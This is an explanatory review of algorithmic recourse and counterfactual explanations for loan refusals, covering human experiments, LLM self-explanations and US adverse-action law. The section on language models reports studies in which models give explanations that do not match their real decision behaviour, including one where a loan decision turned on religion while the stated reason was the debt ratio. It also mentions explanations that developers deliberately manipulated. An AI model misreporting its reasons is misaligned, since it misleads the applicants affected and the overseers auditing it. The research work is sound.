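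Repeated retraining may eventually stop invalidating advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* looks for stable models, which retraining leaves unchanged even after people have responded to them. It proves that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the model is linear, the lender's measure of error meets certain conditions, and changing one's inputs is hard enough. If changing them is easier, there is no such guarantee.

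### Whether a lender should honour its advice

Rawal and colleagues argue that a lender must be able to approve anyone who does everything it advised, because refusing that person would hurt them and damage the lender's credibility. The lender could keep a copy of the old model and use it for people who reapply after following its advice. Our applicant would then need 225,000 points even if everyone else needed 230,000.

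In their 2022 paper, König and colleagues argue that advice should either stay valid indefinitely or come with a clear expiry date. They also point out that if a lender guarantees advice that doesn't make applicants more likely to repay, it commits itself to decisions it knows to be wrong. For the 100 applicants above, honouring such advice would cost the lender $80,000, while honouring advice that raised their chance of repaying to 95% would earn it $90,000. A lender that had to keep its promises would therefore have a good reason to give advice that helps applicants repay.

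Guaranteeing loans to applicants who follow the lender's advice can become expensive, even if the advice was good. If a recession lowers the chance of repayment at the old boundary from 50% to 40%, 100 guaranteed loans there would lose $20,000. It seems fairer for the lender to bear this loss than for the applicant to have wasted a year. The lender decides when to retrain the model, can spread the loss over many customers, and can limit it in advance with an expiry date or a margin of safety. But if the lender has only 40 loans to give, every guarantee takes a loan away from someone who may now have a higher score, so it should guarantee only as many as it is willing to set aside.

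A guarantee would not fix explanations that were misleading from the start. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) showed that developers can build a neural network whose counterfactual explanations are misleading. The manipulation worked with several common explanation methods, including the 2017 search and DiCE, though the researchers did not test other kinds of model, such as decision trees. An auditor who sees only a lender's explanations therefore can't be sure that its model treats applicants as the explanations suggest.

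## From 2021: experiments on how people use the explanations

Nearly all the results so far are scores that researchers computed without needing anyone to read the suggestions or act on them, such as how far a suggestion lies from an applicant's real inputs or how often it still works after the model is retrained. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of the papers included any test with people, and about 7% tested specific properties of the method they proposed.

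The existing experiments measure different things: whether a refused applicant likes the explanation, whether she can predict whom the lender will approve, whether she chooses a sensible plan for her next application, and whether she carries it out. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Predicting the decision

Warren and colleagues recruited 127 people online to try out SafeLimit, a simulated app that assesses whether someone has drunk too much to drive. It uses five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, gender, how long the person has been drinking, and whether their stomach is full. Participants made 40 predictions and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also got a counterfactual explanation (John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4), another got a causal one (John is over the limit because he drank 4 units),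 and a third got only the answer. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without feedback.

| What participants saw | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group outscored the outcome-only group, but by fewer than four questions in 80. Its lead over the causal group could easily be due to chance. Yet people were clearly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more.

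Participants improved with practice on gender and stomach fullness but not on alcohol, weight or time, whatever explanation they got. Warren and colleagues suspect that inputs with many possible values are harder to learn. If so, loan decisions would be hard to learn too, because salary and savings can take thousands of values.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared counterfactual and causal explanations of decisions about drink-driving and about a less familiar subject. According to a later summary by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, the counterfactual explanations improved the accuracy of people's own decisions more than the causal ones did.

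The content of a counterfactual explanation can matter much more than the choice between counterfactual and causal wording. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the United States to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan. A random forest trained on public loan data made the decisions, using the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. About half the participants saw a single sufficient value for each input, such as an income of $854. The others saw a range for each, such as $412 to $1,013, and any application with all four values inside their ranges was certain to succeed.

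Participants answered twelve questions of three kinds. They picked the change most likely to get an application approved, predicted the decision on a new application, and identified the input of an approved application where a small change was most likely to reverse the decision. Those who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. They also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.33 out of 25 compared with 13.49.

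Participants' comments suggest why. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 described judging an application by how close it came to the suggested one. That rule fails for the two-input lender. Suppose it tells our applicant that a salary of $75,000 with savings of $30,000 would be enough. An application with $500 less salary is very close, but scores 224,500 and fails. One with the same $75,000 salary and savings of $60,000 is much further away, but succeeds. If the lender instead gives ranges of $75,000 to $90,000 for salary and $30,000 to $40,000 for savings, she can check whether her figures fall within both.

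However, the design favored ranges. The explanation was next to each question, and VanNostrand and colleagues had created the answer options by altering applications to fit the explanation and then adjusting some of the values. Participants who were given ranges could therefore look up many of the answers in the explanation. Being able to do this is useful to an applicant, but it doesn't mean she understands the model.

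The researchers also compared tables, sentences and diagrams with number lines. They detected no difference in understanding, but people took about six minutes to answer the questions with diagrams and about eight with sentences. In a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues, summarised by VanNostrand and colleagues, people who saw several counterfactuals understood more than those who saw one.

### Choosing what to do

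Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used a game to measure how well people acted on explanations. Players kept a pack of aliens and chose how many leaves of five plants to feed them. A good diet made the pack grow and a bad one made it shrink. The pack's growth depended on the second plant, but only if the diet also included one or two leaves of the fourth plant or at least four of the fifth. Nobody told the players this rule. The game had twelve rounds, and after every two, players saw which diets would have worked better.

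One group saw the closest better diet, and the other saw only diets from the model's training data, which is one way of making counterfactuals plausible. Kuhl and colleagues expected plausible diets to teach people more. They recruited 100 players and analysed the results of 74, after removing those who had rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers. The players who saw the closest diets ended up with larger packs, and the difference was statistically significant in the last two rounds.

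They could not explain their success any better than the other group. When asked which plants mattered, they classified 2.85 of the five correctly on average, compared with 3.21 in the plausible group and 2.5 for random answers. The two groups also gave the explanations nearly identical ratings for helpfulness, 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5, so a survey alone would not have shown the difference in performance.

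Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes may be easier to learn from, and that people who know nothing about aliens can't benefit from seeing realistic diets. The result supports using the closest counterfactual to help people learn how a model behaves, but it is weak evidence about whether lenders should give plausible advice. Players could choose any diet equally easily, so plausible advice was no easier to follow than any other. They could also try again within seconds, whereas a loan applicant may get one attempt a year.

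Two of the researchers behind ROAR, the method that adds a margin of safety to advice, later tested advice on people. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked participants to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications an employer had rejected. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star. Their plan had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent and risked eviction. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for a successful plan that took one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three, though in practice no successful plan took fewer than two.

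The employer's model did not take the course timetable into account. In the "aligned" timetables, a student could complete the courses suggested in the explanation in two semesters. In the "misaligned" ones, those courses took three semesters, although a different choice of courses would have worked in two.

In the main experiment, with 100 participants, Upadhyay and colleagues compared a counterfactual explanation with a ranked list of the three most important skills, which they call reason codes. In two further experiments, they compared the list with a bar chart of each skill's importance (100 participants) and with a pair of counterfactuals (102 participants). Every participant used both kinds of explanation in their experiment. The number of semesters is an average over successful plans only.

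| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| | Ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| | Ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| | Ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

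Participants did not get noticeably more students accepted with a single counterfactual than with the list. When the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual's advice, roughly nine in ten successful plans based on it took three semesters, compared with about half of those based on the list. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely even though they knew the student might be evicted. With the list, they more often skipped the most important skill when its courses came too late and took other courses instead.

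The experiment showed that people rarely departed from the advice when they had a good reason to. The delay itself was expected, because the researchers designed the misaligned timetables so that anyone who followed the counterfactual exactly would need three semesters. A lender's advice could easily conflict with an applicant's circumstances in the same way. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of someone who can't work extra shifts because of childcare but could use less of her credit limit. If the explanation mentions only income, she may not think of the second option.

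About 16 more students in every 100 were accepted with two counterfactuals than with the list, and the advantage held for each type of timetable. In a further set of timetables, where only one of the two suggestions fitted into two semesters, participants mostly chose that one and took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with the list. When neither fitted, nearly everyone who succeeded took three semesters. Whether two counterfactuals are better than a list therefore depends on how much a semester's delay matters compared with a refusal. The averages in the table don't answer this, because they leave out any fast plan that failed.

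The ranked list also had advantages that a real lender's list may lack. The employer used a simple model in which more of any skill always helped, the ranking came from the model's true weights, and a student could improve every skill by taking a course. On real lending data, Cheon and colleagues found that many lists of reasons contained no input that could reverse the refusal on its own, so even careful readers can't work out a good alternative from them.

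### Why people like an explanation

In all three experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the other explanation to the ranked list, although the list did best when the timetable was misaligned. Those who chose counterfactuals liked having exact numbers to aim for. Some who chose the list found counterfactuals misleading because one successful example didn't show what else might work. Others felt that the list left them more choice.

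Preference and performance sometimes align. VanNostrand and colleagues found that people who rated their own understanding higher also tended to answer more questions correctly, perhaps partly because ranges raised both scores. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that counterfactual explanations can improve comprehension without making people more satisfied. This is the reverse of the pattern in the SafeLimit experiment, so a satisfaction survey is a poor substitute for testing what people can do.

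Satisfaction still matters to the person who has been refused. In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) argue that people affected by a decision have different needs from people who use an AI system in their work, and that one of their primary needs is an explanation they can act on. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire for rating how actionable an explanation is. Across two studies, its ratings agreed with the choices that other participants made when they compared explanations in pairs. The questionnaire can therefore help designers identify explanations that people believe they could act on, though acting on them may be harder than people expect.

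Applicants may also disagree with researchers about which advice is easiest. Most methods assume that the advice with the smallest distance is the most acceptable. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, examined such measures in a study with people. Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima (2025), in *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*, wrote that recent studies had cast doubt on this assumption, and proposed a new measure. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, wrote that nobody had yet seriously compared the existing measures of effort, by computation or with people.

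The human evidence can be limited. In an earlier evaluation, for *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), three undergraduate research assistants with a background in computer science judged advice for 100 profiles from census data. The researchers told them each person's preferences and asked them to imagine being that person. This can show whether advice fits the stated preferences, but not whether real people have those preferences.

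Kenny and colleagues also propose estimating effort with language models instead of human labellers. This would cost little and might work well for changes that most people find similarly hard. But someone would still have to compare the estimates with the judgements of people who would have to make the changes, and one applicant can find a change easy that another with an identical file finds impossible.

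Upadhyay and colleagues summarise a study of a tool called GAM Coach. People in the study liked plans built around their own stated limits and preferences more than standard counterfactuals. This result supports asking applicants what they can change, although the study mostly measured opinions.

### What people take an explanation to mean

A true statement about a model can leave people with false beliefs about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two experiments with 364 people in total. In the first, 93 participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine facts about him, including his education, whether he owned an office plant and whether he rented a penthouse.

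One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also got a counterfactual explanation for each fact, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend each change to Tom as a way to earn more.

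Participants who saw the explanations were more likely to treat the facts as causes of a higher salary. The explanations didn't justify this, because a system can use office plants to predict salaries even if buying a plant doesn't raise anyone's salary. In the second experiment, a reminder that AI systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, weakened the effect.

A loan decision does depend on the inputs, so an applicant who believes that more savings would get her approved is right. She would make the corresponding mistake if she concluded that whatever raises her score also makes her better able to repay.

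People also bring their own ideas about how a lender ought to work. In VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the explanation suggested particular values. Some explanations advised asking for a larger loan, which struck people as illogical, and a few wondered whether the lender was predatory. Experts can have trouble too. Judges interviewed by Yacoby and colleagues at first misinterpreted counterfactual explanations of a pre-trial risk score and eventually ignored them, according to a summary by Upadhyay and colleagues.

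None of these experiments tested how people read the unstated "all else being equal". Tešić and Hahn came closest, but they asked whether a change would raise Tom's salary, not what else would change with it. VanNostrand and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by showing the unchanged inputs in grey beside the changed ones. Warren and colleagues changed one input at a time, and did not ask whether someone who had been drinking for longer would also have drunk more. The warning that applicants may expect advice to still hold if their other inputs change is sensible, but these experiments don't show whether applicants expect this.

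Researchers could use the two-input lender to test which reading people use. They could show people the lender's formula, tell them that our applicant saves 30% of any extra pay, and ask whether she would have been approved with a salary of $85,000, and then with savings of $28,000. The fixed-inputs, interventional and backtracking readings each give a different pattern of answers. If many people gave each pattern, a lender could not assume that everyone would understand the bare sentence the same way.

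### Imagined refusals and real ones

These experiments did not measure whether people carry out a plan. The career counsellors chose courses with a few clicks, and nobody had to attend one. An applicant who needs another $5,000 in savings may have to save for a year. She may give up, or saving the money may force her to change something else the lender considers. Experiments with imagined loans can show that an explanation confuses people or leads them to choose badly, but not how many people would still be following good advice six months later.

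The participants also differ from the people who receive refusal letters. Paid volunteers read instructions because their payment depends on it, and researchers remove those who don't. Upadhyay and colleagues excluded 18 of 118 people from their first experiment, 25 of 125 from the second and 28 of 130 from the third for failing attention checks. A lender can't exclude customers who skim its letters, and it also has to reach people who are angry, worried or ashamed. Someone reading about an invented applicant has little reason to feel that way.

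Upadhyay and colleagues accept that their positive results may not carry over to real decisions, but argue that their negative results show how counterfactual explanations can fail, since real life has more circumstances that a model doesn't include. This is a fair argument that the failure can happen, but how often it happens depends on how often a lender's advice conflicts with an applicant's circumstances, and on whether people follow advice as faithfully when they are spending their own time and money.

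None of these studies followed people whom a real lender had refused. In 2022, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* said that research on recourse still lacked tests on real users, and that such tests are hard to stage because the person has to feel unfairly treated in a decision about her own life. Work from 2026 has not filled the gap. Budde and colleagues simulated applicants' limits, and *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) studied people's mental models and satisfaction.

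A lender could run the missing test by randomly varying the explanations in its refusal letters and recording who reapplies, what has changed in their files and who gets a loan. It would also need to record who repays, because a letter could help people get loans without making them better able to repay, for example by prompting them to borrow money for a day to raise their savings balance.

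## From 2023: language models that explain their own decisions

A lender could give our applicant's file to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask it to decide on the loan and to say what would have changed its decision. The model might refuse her and write, "With savings of $30,000, I would have approved you."

Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It reads like any other counterfactual explanation but is produced differently. A search over inputs tries changed values on the lender's model and keeps the ones that reverse the decision. A language model generates the explanation as it generates any other text, without rerunning the application with savings of $30,000, so someone has to check whether the explanation is true.

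### Testing an explanation

The usual test has five steps:

1. Give the model an application and record its decision.
2. Ask it for the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision.
3. Give it the changed application in a new conversation.
4. Record whether the decision is reversed. If it is, the explanation is valid.
5. Compare the size of the change with the smallest one that would have been enough.

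Suppose a language model makes the same decisions as the two-input lender and tells our applicant that she needed savings of $60,000. This is valid, since she would score 375,000, but adding $5,000 to her current savings would have been enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a suggested change exceeds the closest valid one by its "excess distance". This measure divides the change in each input by that input's full range, averages the results, and subtracts the same figure for the closest valid change. If salaries run from $0 to $200,000 and savings from $0 to $100,000, the suggested change measures 0.175 and the closest one 0.025. The excess is 0.15, or 15% of the greatest possible distance. If the model had suggested savings of $27,000, the change would have been smaller, but she would have scored 210,000 and still been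 refused.

The last step is the hard one because nobody has a formula for a language model's decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues therefore made their tasks small enough that they could ask each model about every possible case.

### Valid or close, but rarely both

They tested seven models on three tasks. The first was to use a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations). The second was to use a house's size and numbers of rooms and floors to predict whether it cost more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations). The third was to use four facts about a patient to predict whether they had heart disease (1,936 combinations). The predictions didn't need to be accurate, because the test compares each model only with itself.

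The researchers asked for explanations in two ways, once without mentioning the size of the change and once asking for the smallest change. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, where "exact" is the share of explanations that gave the closest valid change.

| Task | Any change: valid | Any change: excess | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess | Smallest change: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
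| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 | 26% |
| House price | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 | 24% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 | 18% |

When o3 could make any change, it often chose an extreme one. To get a house's price over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. That explanation is accurate for the model but almost useless to a seller. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most of o3's suggestions were too small to change its answer. Across all seven models, between 10% and 67% of these suggestions were valid, depending on the model and the task.

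Excess distance covers only valid suggestions, so it doesn't show how far the invalid ones missed. If most missed narrowly, a small margin of safety would have made them valid.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause in 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model and found no attempt to predict its own decision on the changed case. The model reasoned as though some other system would be deciding. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Unstable decisions didn't explain the failures, since 91% of one model's invalid suggestions failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic didn't explain them either, at least for the stronger models, since o3 always picked the closest of four cases when asked.

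Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran a similar test on seven open models and six datasets, measuring validity and the amount of text changed. One dataset had 70 invented yes-or-no decisions, including some about loans. Five of the models produced valid explanations for 84% to 90% of these decisions, and the other two for well under half.

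The models did much worse on school mathematics, where none exceeded 13%. In one problem, the answer was the final weight of a box of sweets, 16 pounds. The researchers asked a Llama model to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed a starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the right answer 22. When the researchers gave the model the revised problem afresh, it answered 26.

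The new conversation in step 3 mattered a great deal. When the earlier exchange was kept in view, one Mistral model's validity on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%, although the correct answers were the same either way. The model was probably repeating the answer it had been asked to aim for. But on the invented decisions, keeping the exchange in view lowered validity for most models. Our applicant's next application would arrive without the old conversation, so only the test in a new conversation is relevant to her.

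### What changed in 2026

The companies have since replaced these models, so the 2025 failure rates may not apply to current ones. Larger models seem to do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models film reviews to classify and pairs of sentences to compare. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that reversed the model's own answer.

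Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to identify the key words before editing them. The edits became smaller and closer to what human readers had marked as important, but the edits reversed the model's answer less often. An explanation can therefore become more convincing while becoming less true. The researchers could measure how much of the original text remained, but not whether a smaller edit existed, because nobody can try every possible text.

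Other researchers test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a changed case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this test for language models as "counterfactual simulatability". The test covers an explanation's generality, which is whether it lets people make predictions about new cases, and its precision, which is whether those predictions are right.

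*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other models acted as observers and predicted each model's answers to changed cases, with and without its explanation. If an observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

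That is useful but far from reliable. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, and even the better models' explanations did so in 6% to 9% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations help human readers too, although the benefit depends on how researchers construct the changed cases.

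*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) found less encouraging results when it tested the reasons listed by eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models. It changed each factor and counted how often the output changed. When the models gave recommendations, their rankings of the factors had a correlation of only 0.35 with the measured effects. In 58% of those responses, a factor the model hadn't cited had more effect than one it had cited.

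Researchers have not settled whether a model has special knowledge of itself. In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations produced a gain only 2 to 4 percentage points larger than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models on records of how edits to a prompt had changed their behavior. The models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, but a different model trained on the same records did just as well.

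A lender can run the changed application instead of settling this question. Karvonen and colleagues ran each edited input 30 times, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two misleading labels. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the model run the check itself by sending the changed case to a fresh copy of itself. The language model then only proposes changes, and the lender can discard those that fail before writing to the applicant. The remaining advice is valid, though the applicant may have an easier option.

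### Changing one fact in a written application

A real application may be a letter, which creates a further problem because changing one value can make another statement false. Suppose ours contains the sentence "I earn $75,000 and have saved $25,000, a third of a year's pay," and we want to know whether a salary of $100,000 would have been enough. If we change only the salary, the savings are no longer a third of a year's pay. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by putting each case into a fixed template, in which they could change one value and leave the rest alone.

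If we change only the salary, the letter contradicts itself, because it still describes her $25,000 in savings as a third of a year's pay when it is now a quarter. The model might then refuse her because she seems careless or dishonest. If we also change "a third" to "a quarter", her savings stay the same but she looks less thrifty, which a language model may take into account. If we keep "a third" and raise her savings to $33,333, we have changed two facts, much as we would on the backtracking reading. On the fixed-inputs reading, we should keep every other input the same, but a letter has no list of inputs.

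Rewording alone can also change the answer. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, varying signs of age, education, class and region while keeping the facts. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about whether to pay money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons. Changes to relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as style, so most reversals after a substantial change of fact are probably due to the fact. But an applicant near the boundary between approval and refusal could still be refused because of how she worded her application.

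Keeping the facts unchanged in a rewrite is also hard. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites. One flagged changes of fact that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them, and the other in 11.7%. The disagreements persisted among rewrites that neither model had flagged.

A good test therefore needs a comparison edit that shouldn't matter. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used one with small open models. Asked which film's director had died later, a model ruled out one film, saying that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning it, the model switched to that film. Adding a sentence about Chilean football instead made no difference. Over many such questions, adding the missing fact to the rejected option had clearly more effect than adding an irrelevant sentence in one set of tests,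 but not in two others. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect when added to the option the model had rejected by name than to one it hadn't mentioned.

A language model's explanation of a loan decision sometimes omits the detail that changed the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on invented loan applications, varying one detail at a time. In one pair, a single sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. When the model refused the loan, it called the applicant's ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern; when it approved the loan, it said that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. An applicant who read the refusal would conclude that she had to pay off debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it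 cited religion in only 12% of the responses where the decision changed.

### Who decides and who writes the letter

Those loan decisions came from experiments. Public evidence about how lenders use language models is thin. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), a trade-press report from October, banks use AI tools to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Language models are well suited to drafting memos, but the scoring tools may not be language models, and neither task is the same as approving or refusing a loan.

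A refused applicant may be more likely to receive a letter in which a language model explains another system's decision than to have a language model decide her case. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested 20 models on this task, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The decisions came from written rules for areas such as public housing, food assistance and access to computer systems, so a program could check exactly what would reverse each refusal.

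In one case, a family had assets over the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them from public housing. The model's explanation was accurate but mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on it would be refused again. The same could happen to our applicant if her lender set separate minimums of $80,000 for salary and $30,000 for savings, and the letter mentioned only savings.

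When several rules were involved, the five commercial models cited enough facts to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of cases, and the smallest open models did so in 23% to 70%. When four or more independent reasons applied, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped nearly all the open models. These figures are upper limits, because an explanation counts as a success if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal, even a change it doesn't suggest. When 13 of the models, mostly small ones, wrote to the applicant directly, the changes they proposed worked as written in only 8% to 56% of cases.

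A lender that has a second model review its letters needs to choose the question carefully. Three reviewing models gave 84% to 89% of explanations a high rating when asked whether the reasons were correct, and their ratings barely separated the useful explanations from the rest. The best reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, separated them almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

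The model also needs to be given the rules. Without them, the success rate of the strongest open model, Gemma-4-31B, fell from 97% to 58%. A lender could instead compute the smallest sufficient change itself and use the language model only to put it into words. But when three small models were given that change, their advice worked as written in only 30% to 69% of cases, so a lender using models like these would also have to check the finished letter.

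## What the law requires lenders to tell refused applicants, 1974 to 2026

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before anyone computed a counterfactual explanation. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. It added other grounds in 1976, including race and national origin, according to a history on the US government's govinfo site. In a 1976 passage quoted by Barocas and colleagues, legislators also expected refused applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", for example because they had recently changed jobs.

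Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refused applicant is entitled to the principal reasons, a short list of specific grounds for refusal. A forum member on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, quotes the rule that it is not enough to tell an applicant only that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach its qualifying score. A letter telling our applicant only that she scored 200,000 and needed 225,000 would therefore break the rule.

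Under the Federal Reserve's official commentary on the regulation, lenders may give any number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Barocas and colleagues note that the Fair Credit Reporting Act sets a strict limit of four, which lenders generally observe. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with repayment is unclear, as in the commentary's example, "age of automobile". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly.

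### How lenders may choose the principal reasons

The commentary describes two ways for lenders that use scoring systems to choose the reasons, and it permits any other method that produces substantially similar results. Both methods identify the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

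Suppose people who barely pass the two-input lender's test average $110,000 in salary and $23,000 in savings. As in the earlier SHAP example, all applicants together average $90,000 in salary and $28,000 in savings. Each dollar of savings is worth five points.

| Input | Our applicant's points | Average of those who barely pass | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 75,000 | 110,000 | 90,000 |
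| Savings | 125,000 | 115,000 | 140,000 |

If the lender compares our applicant with people who barely pass, she falls short only on salary, by 35,000 points, so it would write "income". If it compares her with all applicants, she falls short by 15,000 points on both salary and savings, so it would write "income" and "savings". The lender could apparently send either letter for the same file and model.

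As Barocas and colleagues point out, neither method uses the decision boundary as its point of comparison. By the distance measure used in most of the earlier examples, the smallest change that would have got her the loan is $5,000 more in savings. If she receives the letter that says only "income", she might spend a year looking for a better-paid job instead of saving more.

The letter can still be correct, because it lists the factors that counted most against her, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have been enough to get her the loan. Barocas and colleagues connect principal reasons with procedural justice, the idea that a person deserves to know which factors dominated a decision about her, whether or not she can change them. They warn that a counterfactual explanation might hide the importance of a fixed characteristic and leave people thinking they controlled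 the result.

For example, the lender described earlier deducts 2,500 points for every year an applicant is over 40, so our applicant would score 175,000 if she were 50. If the lender mentioned only changes she could make, it would tell her to save another $10,000. If people who barely pass are 40 on average, the principal reasons for her refusal would be income, which puts her 35,000 points behind them, and age, which puts her 25,000 behind. Seeing age listed wouldn't prove that the lender had broken the law, because US law lets certain scoring systems consider age, but she would know to ask whether it had.

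Some researchers, including Ustun and colleagues, have suggested that counterfactual explanations could serve as the notices US law requires. This looks doubtful for our original applicant, because the smallest change that would reverse her refusal concerns savings, while the comparison with people who barely pass gives income. These results are hardly similar, and a lender may not leave out a principal reason. A letter giving both the principal reasons and a counterfactual would be safer for the lender and more useful to her, especially since Cheon and colleagues found that many lists of reasons contain nothing that could reverse the refusal on its own.

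### The withdrawn circulars and Colorado's new law

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, issued two circulars about these notices as lenders adopted more complex models. According to the law firm Mitchell Sandler's *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025), the CFPB explained in the June 2022 circular that lenders must give specific principal reasons even when they use complex algorithms such as machine learning. The other circular, numbered 2023-03, covered the proper use of the regulation's sample forms.

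The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025).

Withdrawing a circular doesn't change the Act or the regulation. Mitchell Sandler saw nothing new in the ideas in the 2022 circular, and the commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors a lender scored. A lender can't avoid this requirement by using a neural network. Applicants have lost a clear official statement of that rule, and perhaps an agency eager to enforce it.

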